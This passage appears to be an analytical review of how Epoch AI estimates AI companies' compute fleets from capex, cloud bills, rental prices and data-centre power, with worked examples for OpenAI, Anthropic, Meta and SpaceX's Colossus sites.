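Epoch has used capex mainly to check other people's estimates. Nvidia discloses that its largest customers together account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia instead estimated the number of chips bought in 2024, at 485,000 for Microsoft and 224,000 for Meta. Epoch averaged the two sources and converted the results to shares of data-centre revenue, which gave 21% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta.

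Epoch AI then multiplied these shares by Nvidia's revenue and divided by each company's capex. The implied share of capex going to Nvidia rose quickly through 2023 and reached 30% in 2024, as one would expect of companies moving their investment into AI. But when Epoch held Meta's share of Nvidia's sales at 11% for 2025, the share of Meta's capex going to Nvidia fell. That looked wrong, since Meta's capex was growing rapidly, presumably because of AI. When Epoch assumed 13% or 14% instead, the share of capex rose slightly, so it raised its estimate to about 13%. It kept Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales at 21%, which implies that Microsoft paid Nvidia about $40 billion, or 36% of its $110 billion capex.

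The adjustment is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. A company that speeds up construction has to pay for land and buildings before it can install anything, so chips can make up a smaller share of its capex for a year even while it buys more of them. Meta could also have moved some spending to AMD. Epoch also sketched a second model, which estimates Nvidia purchases directly from capex, and got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Epoch regards these as consistent with the analysts' figures, but 11% is the figure for Meta that it had abandoned because of the trend test. The difference between 11% and 13% is about 80,000 Blackwells, or 200,000 H100e.

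Meta's statements support the higher number. In January 2024 the company said it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, which would have been 12.5% of Epoch's estimate of all Hopper sales. Meta never confirmed that it met the plan.

This test depends on identifying the customer correctly. In an older version, Platformonomics (2024), a blog that follows cloud companies' capex, calculated that Microsoft's spending with Nvidia reached 43% of its capex by the fourth quarter of 2023. It assumed that Microsoft was the largest of the unnamed customers in Nvidia's accounts. Epoch makes little use of those entries because they generally describe direct customers, many of which are server assemblers that sell on to someone else. The 43% could therefore include chips that went to other companies, and could also miss chips that Microsoft bought through an assembler.

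Capex is much less useful for estimating how many Nvidia chips Google and Amazon bought. Google's capex was about $90 billion in 2025, more than Meta's, yet analysts think it bought fewer Nvidia chips. Both can be true because Google also paid $12 billion to $13 billion for TPUs and probably several times that for TPU data centres as a whole. But the TPU spending is so uncertain that Google's capex is consistent with almost any share of Nvidia's sales. Google would have spent 11% of its capex with Nvidia if it accounted for 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and 27% if it accounted for 13%. Spending on Trainium chips creates the same uncertainty for Amazon, and a large minority of Amazon's capex goes on warehouses and other parts of its retail business.

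For Google and Amazon, Epoch relies on reported orders. The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. An order of that size would be about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year, although customers cancelled or delayed some of the orders when the racks overheated. Epoch put Google and Amazon at about 9% each.

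### The same dollars and the same price

A capex estimate relies on much of the same spending as an estimate from Nvidia's revenue, so it isn't an independent check. When Meta pays for a rack of Blackwells, the payment goes into Meta's capex, and most of it also ends up in Nvidia's revenue, directly or through an assembler. The analyst then divides both figures by the same price per chip. If Blackwells cost $33,000 on average and the analyst uses $39,000, both counts will be 15% too low but still agree with each other.

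The buyer's price does differ a little from the market average. SemiAnalysis reports that the largest cloud companies pay 5% to 10% less for servers than smaller ones do. If the large buyers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With *h* at 50%, the factor is 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount. Epoch raises its chip counts for the large buyers accordingly. For Meta in the example above, this would add 15,000 to 30,000 chips. The correction is small, and it doesn't make the two methods independent, because both still use the average price.

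A buyer's capex can be used to test estimates of how Nvidia's sales are divided among its customers, because total capex comes from the buyer's own accounts. But Epoch already used Meta's capex to set Meta's share at 13%, so a match between the two is not independent evidence for that share.

### From a cloud bill to chips

A developer that rents its chips has little capex to examine, but its cloud bill can take the place of capex:

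H100e = run rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

Epoch AI used this formula for its estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024, drawing the run rate from the totals reported in the press, $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. If spending grew by the same percentage every month, and *g* is the ratio of the second year's total to the first year's, then:

run rate at the end of the first year = first year's total × ln(g) ÷ (1 − 1/g)

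Here *g* is 2.72 and its natural logarithm is almost exactly 1, so the run rate is $2.5 billion ÷ 0.632, or about $4.0 billion a year. Epoch's model also allows for uneven growth in spending. In its median case, spending grew 1.16 times as fast within 2025 as it did on average between the two years. Since the 2025 total is fixed, faster growth during the year means a lower starting point, and the median run rate falls to $3.58 billion. Dividing this by $1.95 × 8,760 gives the 209,000 H100e mentioned earlier, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

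Anthropic has since filed for a stock-market listing, so the inputs can be checked against its own accounts. The company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times its 2024 spending, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The press figures were close, especially as "infrastructure" may cover more than cloud rental. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025, which leaves $5.0 billion for the second.

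Extrapolating the growth between those two halves back to the start of the year gives a run rate of about $3.1 billion. Interpolating between the average rate for 2024 and the rate for the first half of 2025 gives about $3.8 billion. Epoch's $3.58 billion lies between them. At $1.95 an hour, the two new estimates correspond to 182,000 and 220,000 H100e, a much narrower range than Epoch's.

The price is now the less certain input. One-year rentals of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024. Epoch assumes that Anthropic paid less, because it signed longer contracts and used a good deal of cheaper Google and Amazon hardware. Epoch also allows that the bill may have included extras besides chip-hours, and uses a range of $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e-hour. At a fixed run rate of $3.58 billion, that range gives an estimate of 163,000 to 272,000 H100e.

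The same arithmetic works with the revenue of a company that rents out chips. Epoch AI took its estimate of CoreWeave's fleet and assumed rents of $2 an hour for Hoppers and $3 for Blackwells, with customers paying for 80% of the available hours. That gives $4.93 billion of revenue for 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The match is encouraging, but assuming 90% instead of 80% would have given about $5.5 billion, and there is no way to tell from the calculation which percentage is right.

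A signed contract can also overstate what a buyer is currently spending. Meta agreed in 2025 to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. But CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 show only two customers above 10% of its $2 billion revenue, and these were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying at most $200 million a quarter, or $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's annual average. Dividing the contract amount by a rental price would have counted chips that CoreWeave had not yet switched on.

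### What a chip-hour cost in 2026

The cloud-bill formula worked fairly well for 2024 and 2025 because rental prices stayed in a fairly narrow range. In the August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey cited earlier, three-year rentals ran from $1.30 an hour for an H100 to $3.96 for a GB300, which is $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. These prices were also close to the cost of supplying the chips. *Musings* estimates that a five-year contract for a gigawatt of Nvidia compute should cost $55 billion to $65 billion, including the cloud company's profit. Spread over 400,000 GB200s, that is $1.24 to $1.47 per H100e-hour.

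In 2026 demand exceeded supply, and prices no longer fell within the band. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, with the full fee starting in October 2026, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*. That is $11.46 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI presumes that the GPUs are Blackwells. If so, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, and the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the survey prices of a year earlier.

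The fee also covers ordinary processors, memory and other components, but most rentals of AI servers include these too, so they can't explain much of the difference. Urgency probably explains more. The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* reported that Google described the deal as bridge capacity for surging demand, and Dallas Express reported that either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the end of 2026. At this price Google pays about $100,000 a year for each GPU, while building a complete new site costs $100,000 to $125,000 per GPU. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight* reported that SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors that new deployments were paying for themselves in less than a year.

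Anthropic's deal with SpaceX came a few weeks earlier and was cheaper. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. Fortune (2026) put the number of GPUs at roughly 325,000, which works out to $5.27 per GPU-hour. Colossus 1 accounts for 230,000 of them, mostly Hoppers. If the other 95,000 are Blackwells in Colossus 2, Anthropic gets about 516,000 H100e at $3.30 per H100e-hour. Assuming that the payment covered only Colossus 1 would give a figure above $6.

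These two contracts can be used to test the formula because the payment and the number of chips are both public. At $1.45 per H100e-hour, the middle of the 2025 range, Google's payments imply 870,000 H100e, more than three times the real number. Anthropic's imply 1.18 million, more than twice the real number.

Ordinary rental prices rose too, but estimates of the increase differ. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), from iXBT, cites figures from the data company Silicon Data. An H100 went from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August, and a B200 from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, from Asianet Newsable, cites another provider, Ornn Data, whose prices rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200 between January and October. The H100 therefore rose by a larger percentage than the B200 in Silicon Data's figures, but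 by a smaller one in Ornn's. Ornn's later end date may explain some of the difference, and the two companies may be sampling different kinds of contract.

List prices are higher again. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives the on-demand rates that the cloud company Nebius set from 1 October 2026, which are $4.50 for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200. The table converts these prices to H100e-hours and shows how much compute $1 billion a year would rent at each:

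| Price evidence | Per chip-hour | Per H100e-hour | H100e for $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis survey, August 2025 | $1.30–3.96 | $1.30–1.60 | 71,000–88,000 |
| Silicon Data, B200, August 2026 | $5.50–5.80 | $2.17–2.29 | 50,000–53,000 |
| Silicon Data, H100, August 2026 | nearly $3 | nearly $3 | about 38,000 |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | $5.27 | about $3.30 | 34,000 |
| Nebius list price, B200, October 2026 | $8.50 | $3.36 | 34,000 |
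| Nebius list price, H100, October 2026 | $4.50 | $4.50 | 25,000 |
| Google and SpaceX | $11.46 | about $4.50 | 25,000 |

Long contracts no longer guarantee a low price, at least in China, where export controls restrict supply. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up* reported a five-year offer of H200s in October 2026 at 22.92 yuan (a little over $3) per chip-hour, about twice the price of an H200 in the 2025 survey.

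Even a reliable index of today's prices wouldn't show what a developer pays, because many of the developer's contracts date from earlier years. SemiAnalysis describes five-year terms as typical. A developer spending at a rate of $10 billion a year, half on old contracts at $1.50 per H100e-hour and half on new ones at $4.50, would get 381,000 H100e from the old contracts and 127,000 from the new ones, for a total of 507,000. Dividing the whole bill by the average of the two prices, $3.00, gives only 381,000, because the old contracts provide three-quarters of the compute for half the money.

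An outsider usually doesn't know how much of the bill is at each price. The estimate could be as low as 254,000 H100e if the whole bill is at the higher price, or as high as 761,000 if it is all at the lower one. The split can also change quickly. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX are due to reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, two and a half times the amount agreed in May, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026).

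## Counting chips from electric power

Electric power is a steadier basis for counting chips than a cloud bill, because the rent for an H100 can rise by half within a year while the power it needs barely changes. This holds only if the analyst knows what the power figure covers and which chips the power supplies.

### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

The calculation has three steps:

IT power = facility power ÷ PUE

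chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × IT overhead)

H100e = chips × H100e per chip

Server power per chip is the power of a whole server divided by the number of AI chips in it. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) gives about 10,200 watts for Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server, or 1,275 watts per chip. The chip itself accounts for 700 watts, and its share of the server's ordinary processors, memory, switches and network cards accounts for the other 575.

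IT overhead allows for equipment outside the AI servers, such as storage, management servers and the switches that connect one server to another. Epoch AI uses 1.14 for every type of chip, based on advice from experts and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 rack. Patel and colleagues add up the parts of an H100 cluster and get 1,389 watts per chip, an overhead of only 1.09. Epoch's values give the following:

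| Chip | Server power per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,275 W | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 |
| Trainium2 | not published | about 871 W | 0.66 | 754 |
| GB300 | 1,944 W | 2,216 W | 2.53 | 1,140 |
| GB200 | 1,833 W | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |

The easiest mistake is to divide IT power by the rated power on the chip's data sheet. For the H100, that means dividing by 700 watts instead of 1,453, which gives 143,000 chips for 100 megawatts of IT power when that much power can run only 69,000. For the GB200, which is rated at 1,200 watts, the same mistake overstates the number of chips by a factor of 1.74. Because the errors differ in size, they distort comparisons between chip generations as well as totals.

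Mixing two versions of a formula causes a smaller error. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents an older database of GPU clusters, multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 for the rest of the IT equipment and then by the PUE, with no separate IT overhead. At a PUE of 1.14, the average it gives for specialised AI data centres in 2023, an H100 needs 700 × 1.82 × 1.14 = 1,452 watts of facility power. Epoch's newer models give almost the same figure, 1,453 watts, for IT power per H100, but only because their IT overhead also happens to be 1.14. An analyst who takes a cluster's facility power from the older database, divides it by the PUE and then by 1,453 watts will get 12% too few chips.

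### Choosing a PUE

PUE can mean an annual average or a peak, and the two can differ noticeably for the same site. Data-centre operators usually publish the average, which is the energy the whole site uses over a year divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. Google's average across its data centres was 1.09 in 2025. To convert capacity, an analyst needs the peak PUE, which is usually higher because cooling systems work hardest on hot days.

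Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. For the same facility power, a PUE of 1.2 gives 17% more IT power than a PUE of 1.4. Air cooling tends to raise PUE, while evaporating water tends to lower it. Epoch AI estimates that facility power is 20% to 50% higher than IT power across the 96 sites in its database, which have a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

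### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI's finance chief published the power figures behind the estimate of 1.74 million H100e. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote that OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. She didn't say when in each year, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart that labels them as year-end figures and marks the 2025 figure as an estimate.

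The conversion depends on which chips OpenAI was renting. OpenAI mostly rents under long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes chips stay in the fleet once they arrive. It also assumes each year's additions had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales outside China, shifted by about three months to account for deployment lag. It weights the mix by power because a Blackwell uses more power than a Hopper. By the end of 2025, the modeled fleet has about 1.5 Hoppers for every Blackwell, which means roughly two-thirds of the power added that year went to Blackwells.

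A simplified version of the calculation looks like this:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at year end | 200 MW | 600 MW | 1,900 MW |
| Power added | 200 MW | 400 MW | 1,300 MW |
| Chips added | A100s and Hoppers | Hoppers | one-third Hoppers, two-thirds Blackwells, by power |
| H100e per megawatt | about 500 | 688 | 1,036 |
| H100e added | 100,000 | 275,000 | 1.35 million |
| Total H100e | 100,000 | 375,000 | 1.72 million |

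The A100, which preceded the H100, had about a third of its peak 8-bit speed, so a megawatt provided less compute in 2023. The full model gives 384,000 H100e for the end of 2024 and 1.74 million for the end of 2025. OpenAI's power grew 9.5 times in two years, but its compute grew about 17 times because the newer chips provide more compute per watt.

To see why the 90% interval is as wide as 1.25 million to 2.19 million, one can start from the central estimate and change one input at a time across the range that Epoch AI allows:

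| Input | Epoch's range | OpenAI's H100e at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the 1.9 gigawatts | about 34 MW either way | 1.71–1.77 million |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | 0.90 to 1.20 times the stated power | 1.51–2.01 million |
| IT overhead | 1.00 to 1.35 | 1.47–1.98 million |
| Deployment lag | half a quarter to two quarters | 1.44–2.02 million |
| PUE, if the figure is facility power | 1.1 to 1.7 | 1.02–1.58 million |

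If accuracy, overhead and lag all had the values in their ranges that imply the least compute, the total would be only about 1.05 million. Epoch draws these inputs independently, so they rarely all err in the same direction, and the published interval is narrower than combining the extremes would suggest. Rounding hardly matters for 2025, but a 50-megawatt rounding error would be a quarter of the 2023 figure.

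The deployment lag matters because a longer lag means that OpenAI's 2025 additions contained more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells. OpenAI could also have received a different mix of chips from the rest of the market, which the lag doesn't account for. In the simplified calculation, the total would be 1.27 million H100e if all the power added in 2025 went to Hoppers, and 1.95 million if it all went to GB200s. Neither extreme is likely, but even these totals fall within Epoch's interval.

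#### IT power or facility power?

Friar refers only to gigawatts of compute and doesn't say whether the figures include cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they are IT power and a 10% chance that they are facility power, because companies in the industry more often quote IT power and because reading them as facility power would give OpenAI a "surprisingly low" total of just over 1 million H100e.

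The first reason is good, but the second is weaker. Dividing 1.74 million by a PUE gives about 1 million only if the PUE is about 1.7, the top of Epoch's range. At a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the result is between 1.24 million and 1.45 million, which isn't obviously too low for OpenAI. If the two readings are equally likely, the expected number is about 1.5 million. That is still inside Epoch's interval, but it shows how much the central estimate depends on one unstated definition.

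### Where power figures come from

OpenAI's statement covers its whole fleet, but few companies publish such a total. Most power estimates describe a single site, and analysts piece them together from company filings, permits and satellite images.

In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute the air. The permit application lists the generators and their capacity. Developers often install enough generators to carry the site's peak load, so their total capacity gives an estimate of facility power. But some sites have far less backup, and Epoch AI says this is increasingly true of the largest ones, so the estimate can be much too low. Permits also describe plans, which may change before construction.

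Satellite images show cooling equipment that is already in place. Almost all the power that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the capacity to remove heat limits the number of chips that can run. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, measures them, and estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

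The cooling overhead exists because power supplies and lights also give off heat. One building at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, for which the model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 megawatts by standard industry conversions.

The method isn't usually this accurate. Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch had another figure to compare with, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it, but Epoch had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that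 Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, which makes the work harder to repeat.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although a single one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

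Comparing several sources for one site can reveal mistakes like these. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some come from direct reports of power capacity and others from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. Epoch AI chose 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy estimate. The highest estimate would imply 29% more chips than that.

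### Capacity and electricity used

A power figure can describe a contract, the rating of installed equipment, the capacity that is running, or the electricity a site consumes. These can differ widely, as they do at SpaceX's Colossus 2.

The Decoder's *SemiAnalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* reported that xAI, now SpaceX's AI laboratory, had contracted for 1,140 megawatts of gas turbines from Solaris, with more than 1.1 gigawatts due online by the second quarter of 2027. This capacity supports no chips until the turbines arrive. The local utility was studying options for between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts of grid power, according to a May 2025 document cited by Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. A year later the site was running without any utility power, so an analyst who relied on the utility's records would have either counted no chips or counted many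 that did not exist.

Nameplate capacity is the maximum given in the installed equipment's specifications. Operating capacity is the part with enough power and cooling to run chips. When Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, satellite imagery suggested that it had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site at 490 megawatts of IT power in April 2026 and 946 in June.

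Electricity used is an amount of energy over time, so the conversion needs one more input. The load factor is the average power that the IT equipment draws, divided by its peak:

IT power = megawatt-hours per year ÷ (8,760 × average PUE × load factor)

Patel and colleagues work through an example with 20,480 H100s, which need 28.4 megawatts of IT power. At a load factor of 80% and a PUE of 1.25, the data centre uses 249,185 megawatt-hours a year. An analyst who knew only the electricity use and assumed a load factor of 60% would estimate 27,300 chips. An analyst who left out the load factor, which amounts to assuming 100%, would estimate 16,400.

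In this example an analyst could leave out both the PUE and the load factor and still get the right answer, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The same cancellation may explain how Patel and colleagues convert a forecast of 90 terawatt-hours a year for the world's AI data centres into about 10 gigawatts of IT power, or 7.3 million H100s. With a PUE of 1.1 and the same load factor, the result would be 11.7 gigawatts and 8.4 million H100s.

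### Testing the method on Colossus

A good test needs a site where the chip count and the power figure come from separate sources. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that CoreWeave was heading for 250 megawatts of data-centre capacity, equivalent to 180,000 H100s. That works out to 1,389 watts per chip, their own figure for an H100, so they evidently calculated the chip count from the power. SpaceX has disclosed both chips and power, but those figures may not be fully independent either.

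According to the company's stock-market filing, as quoted by Epoch AI, the first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 megawatts of "compute power", and the second has 110,000 GB300s and 220 megawatts. That is 1,909 watts per GB200 and 2,000 watts per GB300. Both figures are 3% to 4% above Epoch's figures for server power and 9% to 10% below its figures for IT power, so Epoch concludes that "compute power" means server power. It multiplies the first cluster's 210 megawatts by 1.14 to get 239 megawatts of IT power.

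Dividing the power by the number of chips rules out some other readings of the filing. "GB200" can also refer to a module with two GPUs, but 220,000 GPUs sharing 210 megawatts would have only 955 watts each, less than the rated power of the GPU alone. The figures are also too high to be the chips' rated power. They are unlikely to be facility power, because a GB200 would need about 2,500 watts at a PUE of 1.2, and the filing's figure is almost a quarter lower.

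It is much harder to tell whether the 210 megawatts are server power or IT power. If they were IT power, the overhead would be 1.04 instead of 1.14, which is well within Epoch's range. Physical evidence from the site slightly favours this reading. The filing's figures for Colossus 2 add up to about 830 megawatts by June 2026, which Epoch converts to 946 megawatts of IT power. But Epoch's analysis of the cooling equipment suggests that the site could support about 850 megawatts of IT power, and its analysis of the turbines suggests about 900. Given the errors in these methods, the evidence fits either reading. The choice changes the site's IT power by 14% but doesn't affect the chip count, which SpaceX disclosed.

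SpaceX may also have calculated its megawatt figure by multiplying its number of chips by Nvidia's power specifications. In that case, the close match shows which specification the company used, but not how much power the servers need.

Colossus 1 gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, which come to 310 megawatts of server power or about 350 megawatts of IT power. (Epoch puts the site's IT power at 340 megawatts because it uses about 1,390 watts per Hopper for this site.) Anthropic, which now rents the whole site, announced "more than 300 MW" and over 220,000 GPUs. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) also puts the site at about 300 megawatts. Epoch presumes that Anthropic meant IT power, but server power fits at least as well. Dividing 300 megawatts by the chips' rated power gives about 390,000 chips, which is 70% too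 many.

#### The one-gigawatt total

The combined figure for both sites doesn't fit so neatly. SpaceX reported a nameplate compute capacity of 1.0 gigawatts on 31 March 2026, and its filing attributes about 1.0 gigawatts to the two Colossus sites. By the middle of the year its capacity was 1.4 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. The table compares these totals with the chip counts multiplied by Epoch's power per chip. It assumes that the second cluster at Colossus 2 was complete by the end of March and that another 220,000 GB300s arrived by the middle of the year:

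| | 31 March 2026 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 450,000 | 670,000 |
| Server power | 725 MW | 1,153 MW |
| IT power | 827 MW | 1,315 MW |
| Facility power at a PUE of 1.2 | 992 MW | 1,577 MW |
| SpaceX's figure | 1,000 MW | 1,400 MW |

The March total looks like facility power, but the mid-2026 total is closer to IT power. Rounding can't fully reconcile the two totals. SpaceX's figure grew by about 400 megawatts, which is close to the 428 megawatts of server power the additional chips would need and well below the 585 megawatts of facility power. So the growth fits the definition Epoch inferred from the individual clusters, but both totals are around 250 megawatts too high for it.

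SpaceX may have counted some equipment before it was running. It may also have more chips than the table assumes, since the filing gives "at least" 220,000 for the latest expansion. Smaller sites could account for part of the mid-2026 total, but not for the filing's 1.0 gigawatts, which covers only Colossus. The published figures aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

An analyst who knew only the power totals and the correct mix of chips, and who treated the totals as IT power, would have estimated 1.01 million H100e for March, 21% above the count of 832,000. For mid-2026, the same method gives 1.48 million, 6% above the count of 1.39 million.

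#### What the capital costs add

Construction costs could also help check the estimates for Colossus, but the disclosed costs are even harder to interpret than the power figures. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for the building, land and utilities. It calculates the cost it publishes for each site, such as $12.9 billion for Colossus 1, by multiplying this rate by the site's power, so these costs can't be used to check the power estimate.

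Epoch AI separately gives Colossus's 2024 capex as $6 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 158 megawatts, or about 109,000 H100s, but Epoch estimates that about 167,000 were running at the end of that year. If the $6 billion went only to servers and networks, it would have bought about 159,000, which is much closer. This is plausible because the company converted an old Electrolux factory instead of building a new one. But the company could also have paid for some of the chips in 2025, or financed them in a way that kept them out of its 2024 capex.

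A draft of SpaceX's filing gave a much lower cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure*. For the 430 megawatts in the final filing, that comes to about $1.2 billion, or $5,300 per GPU. A GB200 costs at least six times as much, so the figure almost certainly leaves out the chips. The $2.7 million is about a quarter of Epoch's $12 million per megawatt for construction alone, which fits Morningstar's description of it as roughly a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark.

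Morningstar nevertheless compared this cost with Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month and concluded that SpaceX could recover its AI infrastructure spending in less than a month. At Epoch's full rate, the two clusters cost $18.6 billion, or about 15 months of those payments. Moreover, most of the GPUs that Anthropic rents are at Colossus 1.

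## Upper and lower limits on an estimate

Revenue, spending and power can each give an estimate of a whole fleet. Other evidence only limits how small or large the fleet can be. Evidence that covers part of a fleet, such as one site, sets a lower limit, or floor. Evidence that covers the fleet along with other things, such as a research budget that also pays salaries, sets an upper limit, or ceiling.

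Suppose an analyst thinks a company has between 100,000 and 200,000 chips, with every number in that range equally likely. Satellite images then reveal a site with 50,000 chips. This is consistent with the estimate, but it would also be consistent with an estimate of 60,000 or 2 million, so the analyst has learned almost nothing. A site with 150,000 chips would rule out the lower half of the range and raise its middle from 150,000 to 175,000. If the company's accounts also showed that it couldn't have more than 160,000, the total would be between 150,000 and 160,000, which is nearly as good as a count. If the accounts instead showed a maximum of 140,000, at least one of the two limits would be wrong.

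### Lower limits from known sites

Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, so it is bound to miss some. Its count for a company's known sites is therefore a lower limit on the company's total.

Amazon's Project Rainier campus has about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, by Epoch AI's estimate. As the opening section showed, this sets only a loose lower limit on Anthropic's total compute, but it limits the mix of chips more tightly. Epoch's model puts Anthropic's IT power between 1.0 and 1.9 gigawatts and Trainium2's share of it between 35% and 70%. The model draws the two numbers independently, so it can give Trainium2 as little as 350 megawatts, although Rainier alone had over 600. If Anthropic's total was 1.0 gigawatts, Trainium2's share must have been at least 60%. Correcting the share would lower the estimated compute at 1.0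 gigawatts from about 900,000 to 840,000 H100e, because Trainium2 provides less compute per megawatt than the other chips. Trainium2's power also has an upper limit of about 1.2 gigawatts, which is what all 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon announced would draw.

A lower limit can be too high if the count behind it is wrong. In *Where Are All The Data Centers* (Where's Your Ed At, 2026), the AI critic Ed Zitron notes that only seven of Rainier's 30 planned buildings were operating in October 2025, although Amazon called the project "fully operational". If the planned 2.2 gigawatts are facility power and the buildings are equal in size, seven of them would have about 510 megawatts. At a PUE of 1.2, that would run 490,000 chips, or 320,000 H100e. More buildings may have opened by December, so this doesn't contradict Epoch's number, but a cautious analyst would use 320,000 H100e as the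 lower limit.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s sets a similar lower limit for Meta's AI laboratory. Meta built it in late 2024 and said it would train frontier models there. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory had 248,000 H100e at the end of 2024, with a 90% interval of 124,000 to 480,000. The estimate was bound to exceed this limit, because Epoch had the cluster in mind when it chose the range for the laboratory's share of Meta's chips.

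Meta had also announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s each, and it isn't clear whether these became part of the larger one. If they were separate and the laboratory used all three, the lower limit would be 148,000, which would rule out the bottom of Epoch's interval. But if the laboratory shared the largest cluster with the teams that recommend posts and advertisements, which Epoch thinks unlikely, the lower limit would be below 100,000. The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025 used only 32,000 H100s.

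### Upper limits from company accounts

SpaceX's stock-market filing, as quoted by Epoch AI, reports $1.176 billion in spending on AI research and development in 2024, including what xAI paid to rent chips for research. At $2 per chip-hour, that sum would pay for 67,000 H100s for a year. However, an upper limit on the number of chips requires the lowest plausible price, and at $1.50 per chip-hour the limit rises to 89,000.

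The same $1.176 billion also covered salaries, data, research at the social network X, and perhaps $300 million of depreciation on Colossus 1. Subtracting just the depreciation lowers the estimate at $2 per GPU-hour to 50,000 H100s. The lower limit is 20,000, the number of H100s xAI rented from Oracle to train Grok 2. Epoch uses a range of 20,000 to 60,000.

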